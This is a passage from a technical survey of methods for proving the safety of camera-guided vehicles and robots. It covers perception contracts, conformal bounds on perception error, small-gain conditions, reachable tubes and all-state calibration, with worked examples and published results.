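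The flights were still safe, and 29 of them stayed inside the computed reachable set. The proof's induction can continue after a miss if the next state still lies in that set. The set allows for the worst permitted estimate at every step, whereas real errors partly cancel, so there is usually some margin. On one flight, the misses carried the aircraft outside the set but not outside R.

By the theorem, the contract loop is safe for every sequence of allowed estimates. This result covers the real aircraft on flights where every estimate conforms, but the data do not show how common such flights are. The simulations use the real perception code and do not rely on the contract, but there are few of them. Thirty safe flights out of 30 give 95% confidence that fewer than about 9.5% of flights drawn in the same way would be unsafe. For the drone's 20 flights, this upper bound is 14%. Lowering it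 to 1% would take 299 flights without a failure.

Random simulation can also miss failures that depend on an unlucky sequence of errors. Lin and colleagues simulated a rover navigating around obstacles, with 10,000 runs from each starting state on a grid and random perception errors in each run. A worst-case calculation found many unsafe starting states that these runs had missed, along with the errors that led to collisions.

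Geng and colleagues supply the missing link by treating a whole run as one data point. For each of their regions, they record the largest perception error on each run. Conformal prediction, which turns errors on held-out data into a bound for new data of the same kind, then gives region i a bound that fails on at most a share αᵢ of runs, and the shares add up to α. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, so

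P(the error stays within its region's bound at every step) ≥ 1 − α.

On a run where this holds, the vehicle stays inside the computed reachable sets by the usual induction. If α is 5%, at least 95% of runs therefore stay inside them. How misses cluster within a run doesn't matter, because a run with one miss counts the same as a run with fifty.

Bounding each time step separately would also give a guarantee for the whole run, but it would need many more runs. In the 90-step Mountain Car study, splitting the allowed 5% failure rate equally across the steps would let each bound fail in only 0.056% of runs, and conformal prediction needs about 1,800 runs to give any finite bound at that level. A single bound on the largest error of a run needs 19 runs, and seven regions that share the 5% equally need 139. The study used seven regions, and the errors stayed within the bounds throughout 95.2%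 of 2,000 test runs. A rival method that sets a different bound for each time step achieved 94.2%. Its reachable sets were about a quarter wider in total, but it took 48 hours to verify instead of 256.

The same idea would work for AutoLand. For each of the 30 new flights, engineers could compute the largest ratio of an estimate's distance from the centre to the contract's radius, then multiply every radius by the largest of the 30 ratios. One more flight of the same kind would conform throughout with a probability of at least 30/31, or about 97%. The engineers would then have to recompute the reachable set, and the larger contract might no longer fit inside R.

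Any such probability applies only to flights like those in the data. Li and colleagues list this among the limitations of their method, since its guarantees make sense only if the states and environments in deployment follow the distribution used to build the contract.

### Changing the controller as well

Unlike DaRePC, which keeps the controller fixed and excludes some environments, *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (Ghosh, Pant and colleagues, 2019) changes the controller and keeps the same environments. The method starts with a model in which perception is perfect and chooses controller settings that are safe under that model. A program called a *falsifier* then searches for unsafe runs in a detailed simulator with the real perception module. Data from these runs are used to build a new perception model, new settings are chosen under that model, and the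 cycle repeats. The method succeeds when the falsifier finds no unsafe run within a fixed number of attempts. It fails if no settings are safe under the model or if the model stops changing.

To build the model, an algorithm groups the data from unsafe runs into clusters and draws a box around the states in each cluster. Within a box, two linear functions give the lowest and highest estimates. Outside the boxes, the model assumes no error.

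In a lane-keeping test, the car steered by a weighted sum of its heading, which was known accurately, and its estimated distance from the lane centre. The initial weights were −0.5 for heading and −0.8 for distance. The unsafe runs found by the falsifier showed that the distance estimate was good near the centre and unpredictable elsewhere. Using data from just 11 unsafe runs, the method changed the weights to −3.93 and −0.63, so steering depended mainly on heading. The falsifier found no failures with these weights.

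In a second test, a car had to brake for traffic cones without being hit from behind. While the estimated distance to the cones was above a threshold, initially 25 metres, the controller ignored the estimate and only slowed the car. In the first unsafe runs, the network greatly underestimated the distance to the cones, and the car braked so early that the following car hit it. After an update, the remaining failures involved a broken-down car of nearly the same colour as the cones. The final threshold was 16.5 metres, based on 40 unsafe runs.

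Each change to the controller brings back the circular dependence, because the new settings take the car to states where the model may have no data. Where it has none, the model assumes perfect perception, whereas a crude region errs on the side of caution. The method handles this by testing each new controller in the closed loop instead of relying on old data to cover new behaviour. But the final test is a search for failures, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that finding none doesn't prove the controller safe.

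The search finds errors that DaRePC is likely to discard. The runs that showed the first lane-keeping controller was unsafe were rare and did not appear in uniformly random data. A contract designed to contain 90% of random samples can leave such cases out and still meet its target. Engineers who use DaRePC could run a falsifier on the accepted system to see whether the excluded 10% includes estimates that cause a crash.

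### Methods that remove a premise

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 do without one of the premises used so far, usually by accepting another.

Lin and colleagues remove the need to find an invariant or a closed set. They give every state a safety margin, which is positive outside the failure states. They then work backwards in time to find the smallest margin m(x, t) that the vehicle can encounter from state x at time t. At each state, the calculation picks the error e that minimises

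∇m · f(x, g(x + e)),

where ∇m is the direction in which the margin increases and f is now the vehicle's rate of motion. This is the error that reduces the margin fastest. Starting states with a positive m are safe under every sequence of allowed errors. In a comparison on a rover controlled by a neural network, a widely used tool that propagates sets of states marked 1.9 to 3.2 times as large a volume of states as possibly unsafe.

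Lin and colleagues still assume a limit on the error. In their main rover study, the rover's position error grows by up to 0.1 metres per second in each direction while it drives in the dark, and switching on its headlights resets the error to zero. They calculate how long the rover can safely drive without lights from each state. Since the error depends on time and not on location, the rover doesn't have to stay within a particular region for the limit to hold. However, someone would have to establish the growth rate for every kind of ground the rover might cross.

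Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, remove the error bound. They train a small network to generate the camera image from the state and physical conditions such as lighting, then verify this image generator together with the controller. In an emergency-braking test with colour images, which nobody had verified before, the method determined whether the system was safe for more than 80% of the state space. On the greyscale version, with an older image generator, it did so for the whole state space, while the best previous tool had left 38% undecided.

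The proof applies to the real vehicle only to the extent that the generated images match the real ones. Akinwande and colleagues train the generator on runs in which the controller receives the true state. A controller that acts on images makes mistakes and may reach other states, where nobody has compared generated images with real ones. The circular dependence therefore remains, but it now involves the generator's accuracy instead of the perception error.

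Other methods derive the error bound from geometry, so that it holds at every state in a region and not just for a share of samples. Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, consider a camera that looks at a flat object of known shape, such as a road sign or a runway marking. The *pose* is the camera's position and orientation. They compute the ideal black-and-white image for every pose on a grid and measure the network's error there. For every pose in the region, they then derive the bound

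error ≤ (d + η)(L_I L_h + 1) + L_h n + e_grid.

Here e_grid is the largest error on the grid, η is the grid spacing, and d is the greatest distance between two poses that give the same image. L_I limits how fast the image changes with the pose, and L_h limits how fast the estimate changes with the image. The noise limit n allows up to n² wrong pixels. The reasoning is that every pose lies close to a grid point, so its image and estimate can't differ much from those at that point.

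A black-and-white image changes in jumps as whole pixels flip, so no finite L_I can hold for arbitrarily small movements unless the image never changes, and this step of the argument needs repair. The argument still works if we replace L_I(d + η) with the largest change in the image between any pose and its nearest grid point. Engineers would have to calculate that number, and a fine grid would take a lot of computation, since halving the spacing in six dimensions requires 64 times as many images.

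With that repair, the bound removes the weakest premise of the AutoLand argument, because conformance no longer depends on a sample of estimates. The bound requires the object to be fully visible. It also requires poses that look alike to be close together, which Santa Cruz and colleagues check on sampled poses. A large obstruction or a general change in lighting can exceed the noise limit. Engineers also still need to show that the closed loop cannot leave the region where the bound holds.

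*Perception with Guarantees* (2026) computes a set of possible poses from each image. In simulated 200-by-200-pixel landing images, the set contained the true pose in every sample. It was small near the target and larger at a distance, where different poses look alike. The method still needs a crude region, because it searches a box of poses chosen to be large enough for the whole landing, but the bound no longer depends on errors measured in earlier flights.

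*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) uses marked points in the image, as AutoLand does. Its method checks whether the points agree with one another and bounds the pose error that this check could miss. The part of the bound due to ordinary noise shrinks with the square root of the number of points, and the part due to faulty points shrinks somewhat faster. The bounds on position error are about ten times as large when the method must also estimate orientation, because orientation errors are hard to detect. The method relies on an assumption about how many points can be wrong at once instead of measured conformance. The published curves allow for one or two faulty points, but glare like that DaRePC found near the runway could affect many points together.

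## Weighing error growth against the controller's sensitivity

Safe sets and refined contracts require calculations with sets of states, which take a lot of computation when the state has many coordinates. For some vehicles, engineers can replace most of these calculations with two numbers. One is how fast the perception error grows as the vehicle moves away from the states in its training data. The other is the *gain*, which is how far a perception error of a given size can push the vehicle. If the product of the two is less than one, the error and the deviation can't keep increasing each other without limit. Control engineers call this a *small-gain* argument.

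In *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, Dean, Matni, Recht and Ye apply the argument to vehicles that steer by camera. They assume that the plant is linear with exactly known equations, and that the image depends only on the state. To their knowledge, theirs was the first such guarantee for a vision-based control system.

### Two bounds that depend on each other

The argument uses five quantities:

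- The *training error* R₀ is the largest perception error at any state in the training data.
- The *error slope* S limits how much the error can change with distance. At a state z metres from a training state, the error differs from the error at the training state by at most S × z.
- The *validity radius* r is the distance up to which that limit holds.
- The *nominal deviation* d is the farthest the vehicle would get from the training states with perfect perception. It depends on the route and on disturbances such as wind.
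- The *gain* G is the farthest that perception errors of at most one unit can move the vehicle from where it would otherwise be.

Let D be the vehicle's largest distance from the training states during a run, and E its largest perception error. A vehicle near the training states has a small error. As long as D is at most r,

E ≤ R₀ + S D.

A vehicle with a small error also stays near the training states, because the plant and controller are linear:

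D ≤ d + G E.

For the lane-keeping car, let the centre of the lane be the only training state. An error of 1 metre at one step moves the car 0.5 metres at the next, and half of that displacement remains after each later step. If the same error occurs at every step, the effects add up to 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1 metre, so G = 1. The disturbances add up to 0.05 + 0.025 + … = 0.1 metres, so d = 0.1. The camera's error limit, 0.1 + 0.4|x|, gives R₀ = 0.1 and S = 0.4.

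R₀ and S describe perception, while d and G describe the route, the plant and the controller, so a new controller changes only d and G.

To estimate S, engineers record more images around each training state and take the steepest slope they find, Ŝ. The true slope may be steeper between the samples. Suppose every state within r lies within ε of a sample, and the steepest slope occurs at least τ away from the training state. Dean and colleagues then prove that

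S ≤ Ŝ(1 + ε/τ) + L ε/τ,

where L limits how fast the error can change between any two nearby states. Samples 2 centimetres apart along a line give ε = 1 centimetre. With τ = 10 centimetres, L = 1 and a measured slope of 0.4, the bound is then 0.54. The data don't reveal L, so the size of this margin rests on an assumption. The number of samples also grows quickly with the number of coordinates. Halving the spacing takes twice as many samples for one coordinate and eight times as many for three.

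### Combining the bounds one step at a time

Substituting the bound on E into the bound on D gives

D ≤ d + G(R₀ + S D).

If SG is below one, this becomes

D ≤ (d + R₀G) / (1 − SG).

The right-hand side must also be at most r, because the slope limit may fail beyond that distance. Written as a condition on the gain, this is

G ≤ (1 − d/r) / (S + R₀/r).

The published proof uses the slope limit "as long as" the vehicle stays within r of the training states, and then uses the result to conclude that the vehicle does stay there. Induction over time steps makes this reasoning valid. Suppose D*, the bound on D, is at most r. By definition, D* = d + G(R₀ + S D*).

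1. At the start, no perception error has affected the vehicle yet, so it is at most d from the training states, and d ≤ D*.
2. Suppose the vehicle has stayed within D* up to step t. Since D* ≤ r, the slope limit applies, and every error so far is at most R₀ + S D*.
3. The state at step t + 1 depends only on those errors and on the disturbances. The deviation is therefore at most d + G(R₀ + S D*), which is D* again.

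The induction also rules out an infinite D, which the algebra alone can't do because both sides of the inequality would then be infinite.

For the lane-keeping car, D* = 0.2/0.6 = 0.333 metres, which matches the fixed point found earlier. If the engineers have tested the camera only up to 0.2 metres, the condition requires a gain of at most 0.56, and the car fails it. With tests up to 0.34 metres, the limit is 1.02 and the car just passes.

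The shortcut can give a wider strip than necessary. If the car may start 0.2 metres from the centre, d rises to 0.2 and the formula gives 0.5 metres, although the strip of 1/3 metre is still closed. The formula adds the largest nominal deviation, which occurs at the start, to the largest effect of the perception errors, which takes many steps to build up. A calculation with sets accounts for the fact that the two never occur at the same time.

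### A missing factor in the error bound

The bound on the deviation also gives a bound on the error. Substituting D* into E ≤ R₀ + S D gives

E ≤ (S d + R₀) / (1 − SG),

or 0.14/0.6 = 0.233 metres for the lane-keeping car. The December 2019 text of Dean and colleagues has d + R₀ in the numerator, without the factor S. For this car, the printed formula gives 0.333 metres, which is safe but too pessimistic. When S is greater than 1 and d is not zero, the printed bound is too small.

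The problem appears if the engineers record the perception error in centimetres and the car's position in metres. Then R₀ = 10, S = 40 and G = 0.01, while SG is still 0.4. The corrected formula still gives 23.3 centimetres, but the printed one gives (0.1 + 10)/0.6 = 16.8 centimetres, which the real error can exceed.

The mistake doesn't affect the bound on the deviation, and it is harmless whenever the gain is at least 1, since S must then be below 1. The gain is at least 1 for the systems in the paper's experiments because they get their position only from images, so a constant error of 1 metre eventually shifts them by 1 metre.

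### Designing a controller that meets the condition

Engineers can impose the gain condition while they design the controller. Dean and colleagues use *system level synthesis*, in which an optimiser chooses how the closed loop should respond to each disturbance and each perception error, instead of choosing the controller's settings directly. For a linear plant, the achievable responses are exactly those that satisfy a set of linear equations, and the chosen responses determine the controller. G is a sum of the sizes of these responses, so an upper limit on G keeps the problem convex and therefore reliably solvable.

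Suppose the vehicle follows a series of waypoints. Let Δ be the largest distance between one waypoint and the next, T the factor by which this distance turns into tracking error, and q the distance from the planned route to the training data. The condition becomes

(S r + R₀) G + T Δ + q ≤ r.

The three terms on the left can add up to at most r. With the lane camera's figures and a validity radius of 1 metre, S r + R₀ = 0.5. If the route runs through the training data, a controller with a gain of 1 leaves 0.5 metres for tracking error. A more responsive controller with a gain of 1.6 leaves 0.2 metres, so it is acceptable only if it tracks the waypoints much more closely. The terms conflict because a controller that reacts quickly to a real change in position also reacts quickly to a false one. How much tracking accuracy the controller must give up therefore depends on the plant, the quality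 of perception and how far the route strays from the data.

Meeting the condition guarantees a finite error, which may still be large. If SG = 0.95, the factor 1/(1 − SG) is 20. Dean and colleagues therefore add the error bound to the optimiser's objective. The problem is then convex only for a fixed value of the bound, so they solve it for different values and keep the best result.

The plant also limits how small G can be. A lane-keeping controller that removes up to 100% of the estimated offset has a gain of 1, because a constant error makes the car settle where the *estimated* offset is zero. Stronger steering overshoots and raises the gain to 1.5 when the controller removes 120% of the estimated offset, and to 3 when it removes 150%. A gain of 3 makes SG = 1.2, which breaks the condition. No linear controller that relies on the camera alone can keep this car in place with a gain below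 1, so if S is 1 or more, the engineers have to improve the perception module or add another sensor.

The thesis *Machine Learning in Feedback Systems* also designs controllers to withstand perception errors that depend on the state, for autonomous navigation.

### When the condition is necessary

A car's lane camera might have S = 1. Its error could then be exactly −x, so that it reports the centre of the lane wherever the car is. The car would never steer, and a steady wind would blow it off the road. Engineers who know only that S = 1 can't rule out this error, so they can't relax the gain condition SG < 1 for this car, even though worst-case methods often reject systems that would work.

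Dean and colleagues give a similar example for a *double integrator*, an object whose command changes its velocity, which changes its position. Perception estimates both quantities. The controller is the standard design that minimises average squared deviation and effort, and G is its gain. Suppose that when the object is at position x, perception underestimates both position and velocity by x/G. This error has a slope of 1/G, so SG = 1. At any offset, the two errors together cancel the command that would bring the object back. The object can rest there, so the controller no longer stabilises the origin.

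The general result covers every loop in which a constant error has the largest effect. Each such loop loses stability under some error function with a slope of exactly 1/G, so a weaker condition on the gain would allow unstable systems.

The necessity result justifies the gain condition's strictness only for engineers who know nothing about the error beyond the size of its slope. If the lane camera exaggerates every offset, with an error of +S x, then without wind the next offset is 0.5(1 − S)x, and the car returns to the centre for any S below 3. This camera fails the gain condition once S reaches 1, because the condition doesn't account for the direction of the error. Engineers who know the direction can use a less restrictive condition. The necessity result also concerns only stability around a single point without disturbances. It doesn't show that the bound on the deviation is tight,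 and the bound is loose for the car that starts 0.2 metres from the centre.

### Tests with simulated images

Dean and colleagues tested the method on double integrators that move in two dimensions and follow a periodic path. One setting used 64 by 64 pixel images of a blurry white circle on a black background. The other used 800 by 600 pixel dashboard views from the driving simulator CARLA. The training data came from a controller that received the true state and followed the path with small random perturbations. The controllers under test acted on images, so they could take the system to states missing from the training data.

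The tests used three perception maps:

- a linear function of the pixels, for the white circle;
- visual odometry for CARLA, which compares the current image with about 200 stored images taken from known positions;
- a small convolutional network for CARLA, trained on about 30,000 images.

For all three, the error grew with distance from the nearest training state, roughly as a slope limit allows. Dean and colleagues then compared controllers that met the gain condition with two standard designs that ignored it, LQG and L₁ control. LQG minimises average cost under random noise, while L₁ control minimises the worst deviation under errors of bounded size.

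Over 200 runs with each perception map, the controllers that met the condition stayed in a bounded neighbourhood of the training data. The standard controllers drove the system away from the data, where perception failed and caused control to fail. The result for L₁ control is the more informative of the two, because that design already allows for worst-case errors of a fixed size but not for errors that grow as the system moves away from the data.

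The published curves show the median and quartiles of the tracking error, whereas the theorem is about the worst run. Visual odometry may also break the slope limit, since its error can jump when it fails to match features between two images. Dean and colleagues saw no such failure with the robust controller. They suggest that the controller prevented it, which would make sense if the controller kept the camera close to the stored views.

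### Bounds from evenly spread data

A slope limit has to hold at every state near the training data, and an average error can't replace it. Dean and Recht (2020), in *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control*, show why with a one-dimensional system that moves away from zero unless the controller holds it back. Its perception is perfect throughout a tested interval except at one point. At that point, and everywhere outside the interval, it returns zero. Tests at random points in the interval would almost surely find no error. But a reference path inside the interval can take the system to the bad point, and the wrong command there takes it to the edge. From then on the estimate is always zero, and the state grows without limit.

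Dean and Recht therefore look for an error bound that holds at every state in a region at once. During training, a stabilising controller uses a second, simple but noisy sensor to drive the system to positions chosen uniformly at random from the region. At each position, the system records an image and the noisy measurement. The perception map then interprets a new image by averaging the measurements recorded with similar training images.

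The resulting error comes partly from averaging measurements taken at slightly different positions and partly from noise that remains after averaging. A looser definition of "similar" increases the position error but reduces the noise, because the average includes more measurements. With enough data, the total error stays below a known bound throughout the region, with a probability that the engineers choose. The proof requires that each position produce a different image and that images change continuously with position. The bound also includes a constant for how fast the position can change as the image changes, which is hard to measure.

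The bound holds only while the system stays in the region, so the circular dependence remains. It takes a simpler form, though. If the error is at most E₀ everywhere within r of the centre, the slope drops out and the condition becomes

d + G E₀ ≤ r.

The lane-keeping car meets this condition with the earlier error limit of 0.236 metres for offsets up to 0.34 metres, since 0.1 + 0.236 = 0.336, which is below 0.34. SG doesn't have to be below one, because the data already cover the whole region.

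The price is the amount of data. Dean and Recht show that the extra cost of steering by the learned map, compared with a perfect one, shrinks at least as fast as

(σ/n)^(1/(p + 4)),

where n is the number of samples, σ is proportional to the sensor noise, and p is the number of quantities that determine the image. Halving this bound takes 32 times as much data for one quantity, 128 times for three and 1,024 times for six. The method therefore suits problems with few dimensions, which Dean and Recht say are common in robotics.

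### Planning routes that stay near the data

Many vehicles are not linear, and some can choose their route. In *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson extend the approach to both cases. They use *contraction theory*, which studies systems whose possible paths converge over time. Their controller draws the vehicle towards the planned path at a rate λ_c, and an estimator draws the estimated state towards the true one at a rate λ_e. Let a be the vehicle's distance from the planned path and b the distance between the estimated and the true state. Their rates of change satisfy

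da/dt ≤ −λ_c a + L b + w₁,

db/dt ≤ −λ_e b + K a + w₂.

L measures how strongly a wrong estimate disturbs the vehicle, and K measures how fast the perception error grows with distance from the planned path. The remaining terms cover disturbances, sensor noise and the perception error on the path. If the constants held everywhere, both distances would stay bounded forever whenever L K < λ_c λ_e, which is the small-gain condition in continuous time. Chou and colleagues don't need this condition because their routes have a finite length. They calculate how large a and b can become at each moment, which gives a *tube* around the path that contains the vehicle.

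The calculation is valid only in the region where the training images, the controller and the estimator all work. The planner therefore builds a route piece by piece and rejects a new piece if the tube around it touches an obstacle or leaves that region. Each tube starts from the limits at the end of the previous piece, so the planner extends the proof forward in time as it builds the route.

In simulation, Chou and colleagues compared the full method with one version that skipped the validity checks and another that assumed perfect estimates during planning. The table gives the number of runs in which the system left a calculated tube.

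| | Car | Quadcopter | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | 4 | 6 | 17 |
| Training images | 250,000 | 140,000 | 62,500 |
| Runs | 150 | 150 | 100 |
| Full method, either tube | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No validity checks, tube for the vehicle or arm | 90 | 61 | 0 |
| No validity checks, tube for the estimate | 101 | 76 | 44 |
| Perfect estimates assumed, tube for the vehicle | 60 | 142 | not tested |

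One of the car's failures without validity checks began when the planned route left the area that the training images covered. The perception error grew, the estimate drifted, the controller acted on that estimate, and the car crashed. The full method used the same equations, so the difference in outcome came from the checks.

The robot arm had to estimate the orientation of a rubber duck in its gripper to within 0.1 radians on each of three angles. The full method planned movements that achieved this in all 100 runs. Without validity checks, 79 runs succeeded, and in one failure the arm moved so close to the camera that the duck went out of view. An arm that stayed still succeeded in 7. The arm's controller doesn't use the estimated orientation, so a bad estimate can't make the arm leave its planned path. This test shows that a planner can find movements that give good views, but only the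 car and the quadcopter test the full circular dependence.

The guarantee also depends on constants that Chou and colleagues estimate from samples. Their method gives each estimate a chosen probability of being large enough, but only in the limit of infinitely many samples. If a plan relies on three independent estimates at 95% each, the probability that all three are large enough is about 86%. The training images were free of noise and came from a simulator, so a real vehicle would also need a bound on the difference between simulated and real images.

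### Contracts with an adjustable number

The two inequalities for D and E can also serve as contracts. The perception module guarantees an error of at most 0.1 + 0.4q metres if the lane-keeping car stays within q metres of the centre. The plant and controller guarantee a deviation of at most 0.1 + p metres if the error is at most p. Each is a *parametric contract*, in which the strength of the guarantee depends on the strength of the assumption.

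Kim, Arcak and Seshia prove a general result about such contracts in *A Small Gain Theorem for Parametric Assume-Guarantee Contracts*. Engineers start with an assumption that they know to be true and use each component's guarantee as the next assumption for the other. For the car, one round turns a limit of q metres into 0.2 + 0.4q metres. From 1 metre, the limits are

1, 0.6, 0.44, 0.376, 0.350, …

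and they approach 1/3 metre. Every limit in the sequence is valid. The sequence converges because the factor in front of q, which equals SG, is below one, and the classical small-gain theorem is a special case of this result.

The starting assumption has to be true, and *Controller synthesis for interconnected systems using parametric assume-guarantee contracts* (Al Khatib and Zamani, 2020) lists this among its conditions. If the camera loses the lane markings beyond 1 metre, engineers must first show that the car stays within 1 metre. The iteration can't show this, so they need the step-by-step induction or a closed set.

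Parametric contracts can also describe behaviour over time. *A Small Gain Theorem for Parametric Assume-Guarantee Contracts* covers some requirements that a condition hold repeatedly or eventually. Its example shows that congestion on two connected stretches of freeway is only intermittent. A perception contract of this kind could allow a large error for a few frames as long as the error then falls below a limit. A single gain can't express that, because it depends only on the largest error.

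Al Khatib and Zamani extend the theorem to any number of components and design a controller for each. Their algorithm divides the possible assumptions into ranges, designs one controller per range, and switches between them during operation. If the design fails, it tries smaller ranges until it reaches a preset limit. It checks each controller over its whole range by searching for a violation of the contract. Finding none proves that the contract holds only if the search is exhaustive.

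## Calibrating perception over every state, whatever the controller

Most of the methods so far have to show that the vehicle stays where engineers have measured its perception error. That step is unnecessary if the measurements cover every state the vehicle could be in. A robot crossing a furnished room has a limited number of places to be, so engineers can test its camera in all of them, at least approximately. They can't test it in every room, so the bound on perception error has to be statistical. Conformal prediction, which Geng and colleagues applied to whole runs, provides such a bound.

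### A bound from nine drives

Suppose engineers record nine drives of the lane-keeping car and note the largest perception error on each. In order of size, the errors in metres are

0.08, 0.09, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13, 0.14, 0.16, 0.19, 0.23.

If a tenth drive is of the same kind, each of the ten is equally likely to have the largest error. The tenth drive's error therefore has a 1 in 10 chance of exceeding 0.23 metres, which makes 0.23 metres a 90% bound. By the same reasoning, 0.19 metres is an 80% bound. In general, with N recorded errors and an allowed failure rate α, the bound is the kth-smallest error, where k is (N + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Nine drives are too few for a 95% bound, because k would be 10 and there are only nine errors.

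The argument holds for any distribution of errors, provided the ten drives are *exchangeable*, meaning that their errors would be just as probable in any other order. Ten independent drives on the same road in the same weather are exchangeable, but nine drives by day followed by one at night are not.

The 90% is also an average over all the sets of nine drives the engineers might have recorded, and the one set they have may contain easy drives. A bound from nine drives has a 13% chance of covering fewer than 80% of later ones. A stricter version of the method picks a higher rank, so that the bound from the one available data set reaches its target coverage with a probability of, say, 99%. For an 85% bound from 400 errors, this means using the 357th smallest error instead of the 341st.

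### How a calibrated bound can invalidate itself

For example, a robot might be able to reach its goal through a gap between two chairs or by a longer route behind them. It needs a gap of at least 0.6 metres. From the front, its network locates the edges of the chairs to within 0.1 metres. From behind, where mostly thin legs are visible, the network can be wrong by 0.5 metres. On every recorded run, the network estimates the gap at 0.75 metres and the robot drives through, so the largest error in the data is 0.1 metres.

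The engineers now enlarge each chair's box by 0.1 metres on every side to allow for this error. The gap on the robot's map shrinks to 0.55 metres, so the planner sends the robot round the back, where the bound fails. The planner, the network and the room are the same as before, but the enlarged boxes changed the route, and the robot now sees views that the recorded runs never contained. The new runs are therefore not exchangeable with the old ones.

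This is a *closed-loop distribution shift*. The region-based bounds of Geng and colleagues avoid this form of it because only the safety proof uses them, not the controller. New runs therefore resemble the recorded ones until somebody changes the controller. When a robot uses the bound to decide where to drive, its new runs may differ from the recorded ones even if nobody changes the controller.

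### The worst view in each room

Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Perceive With Confidence*, remove the robot's route from the calibration data altogether. Mei, Dixit and colleagues give the full details in an extended version of the paper (2025). Their robot has four legs and must cross a room it has never seen, using a pre-trained network that draws boxes around obstacles. The calibration has five steps:

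1. Collect rooms that are representative of those where the robot will work, with the true positions of all obstacles.
2. In each room, run the network on the view from every state in a fixed set.
3. For each view, find how far the boxes must grow on every side to cover all the obstacles in it. The parts that the camera can't see from that state don't count.
4. Take the largest of these distances as the room's score.
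5. Apply conformal prediction to the scores to get a single distance q, and enlarge every box by q when the robot is in operation.

If one view of a room requires 0.1 metres and another 0.7, the room's score is 0.7, even if no sensible route passes the second viewpoint.

Boxes enlarged in this way can fill much of a room. The robot therefore merges its maps as it moves and counts a place as free once any map shows it as free. Places it hasn't seen remain unknown. In a simulated example, the occupied area shrank considerably after a few updates.

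A single wrong map can make the merged map show an obstacle as free space, so merging would be unsafe with only a per-observation guarantee like DaRePC's. A bound on the room's worst view is sufficient, because every map of a room that satisfies the bound is correct, and so is the merged map.

The last component is a planner that keeps the robot inside the known free space. It rules out any state from which a collision would be unavoidable. When the robot can't see the goal, the planner steers it toward a point on the edge of the free space. Any planner with these safety properties works if the robot knows its own position and the obstacles don't move.

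### Why the guarantee survives a new planner

A room is *good* if, from every state, boxes enlarged by q cover every visible obstacle. Whether a room is good depends on the furniture, the light, the camera and the network, but not on the planner. In a good room, the robot receives correct maps along any route, so a safe planner avoids collisions. If at least 85% of new rooms are good, the robot crosses at least 85% of them without a collision.

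Exchangeability now applies to rooms. The enlarged boxes can change the robot's route through a room but not which room it is in, so the example with the two chairs no longer violates exchangeability. In terms of perception contracts, the validity region covers the whole room and therefore contains every state that any controller can reach, so the premise that Li and colleagues had to assume is automatically true.

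Engineers can also try ten planners without collecting more data or tightening the confidence level, because all ten are safe in the same good rooms.

The probability is over rooms, not over repeated runs in one room, so a robot that works every day in a bad room may collide every day. Someone who owns a single warehouse has only one draw from the distribution and would do better to check that warehouse directly.

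### Simulated and real rooms

Mei and colleagues generated rooms 8 metres square with one to five chairs, using computer models of real furniture. They calibrated the detector 3DETR on 400 of these rooms, with an allowed failure rate of 15%. For comparison, they also calibrated it on the misdetection rate *averaged* over rooms and states, which does not account for closed-loop distribution shift. The first calibration enlarged the detector's bounding boxes by 0.75 metres on each side, and the second by only 0.05 metres.

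In 100 new simulated rooms, the robot with all-state calibration had no collisions. Mei and colleagues also counted *misdetections*, runs in which the robot's free space overlapped an obstacle at any moment, for several allowed failure rates. All-state calibration stayed within the limit every time, while averaged calibration always exceeded it. Averaged calibration falls short because a typical view is easy, but a run contains many views and a single bad one is enough for a misdetection. In another test, with one chair directly between the robot and its goal, averaged calibration and the uncalibrated detector both missed the 85% safety target.

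The hardware tests used a Unitree Go1 robot in 30 arrangements of real chairs. A second set of tests in 15 rooms raised the average speed from 0.4 to 1.5 metres per second.

| | All-state calibration | Averaged calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Enlargement of boxes, slow hardware tests | 0.73 m | 0.02 m |
| Collisions, slow | 3 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Collisions, fast | 3 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Goal reached, fast | 8 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

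The safety gain of "up to 40%" that Dixit and colleagues report comes from the slow tests and is measured in percentage points: 90% of runs avoided a collision with all-state calibration, compared with 50% with averaged calibration. Averaged calibration led to a misdetection in every slow run. All-state calibration reduced misdetections by 93.3%, leaving them in two of 30 runs. Three of the all-state runs ended in a collision, so at least one collision must have had another cause, perhaps an error in the robot's estimate of its own position.

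There were too few hardware runs to confirm the 15% limit. Three collisions in 30 runs are compatible with a true rate of up to 24%. The 20% collision rate in the fast tests is above the limit, but a robot with a true rate of 15% would have at least three collisions in 15 runs about 40% of the time. The advantage over averaged calibration is much larger than chance would explain.

For the fast tests, Mei and colleagues kept the sampled positions and scaled up the speeds, arguing that the calibration would still hold. This is true if the view from a position is the same at any speed, but a depth camera that smears its measurements when the robot moves quickly would break that assumption.

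### The cost in completed tasks

A robot with enlarged boxes sometimes finds no way through. In the simulated rooms, it reached the goal slightly less often than with the other methods. In the fast hardware tests, it reached the goal more often, because the robot with averaged calibration kept hitting chairs, but in four of the 15 runs it neither collided nor reached the goal.

The enlargement turns a chair half a metre wide into an obstacle 2 metres wide. It also narrows a 1.8-metre passage between two chairs to less than 0.4 metres until better views shrink the boxes. Fine-tuning the detector on another 100 rooms before calibration reduced the enlargement from 0.75 to 0.65 metres.

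The shape of the boxes matters more. When Mei and colleagues rotated the chairs, so that boxes aligned with the walls fitted them badly, and sampled more states, the required enlargement rose to 1.10 metres and the robot often got stuck. They then switched to a network that predicts the distance from each point in space to the nearest surface. A point counts as occupied if the predicted distance is below a threshold, and calibration raises the threshold until the occupied area covers every visible obstacle. Calibration used 300 rooms and 812 sampled states. The robot still had no collisions in 100 test rooms and reached the goal far more often than with boxes (the paper gives the improvement as 46% in one place and 40% in another). Much of the lost performance therefore came from describing chairs as boxes, not only from requiring a bound over all states.

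### States between the samples, and people who move

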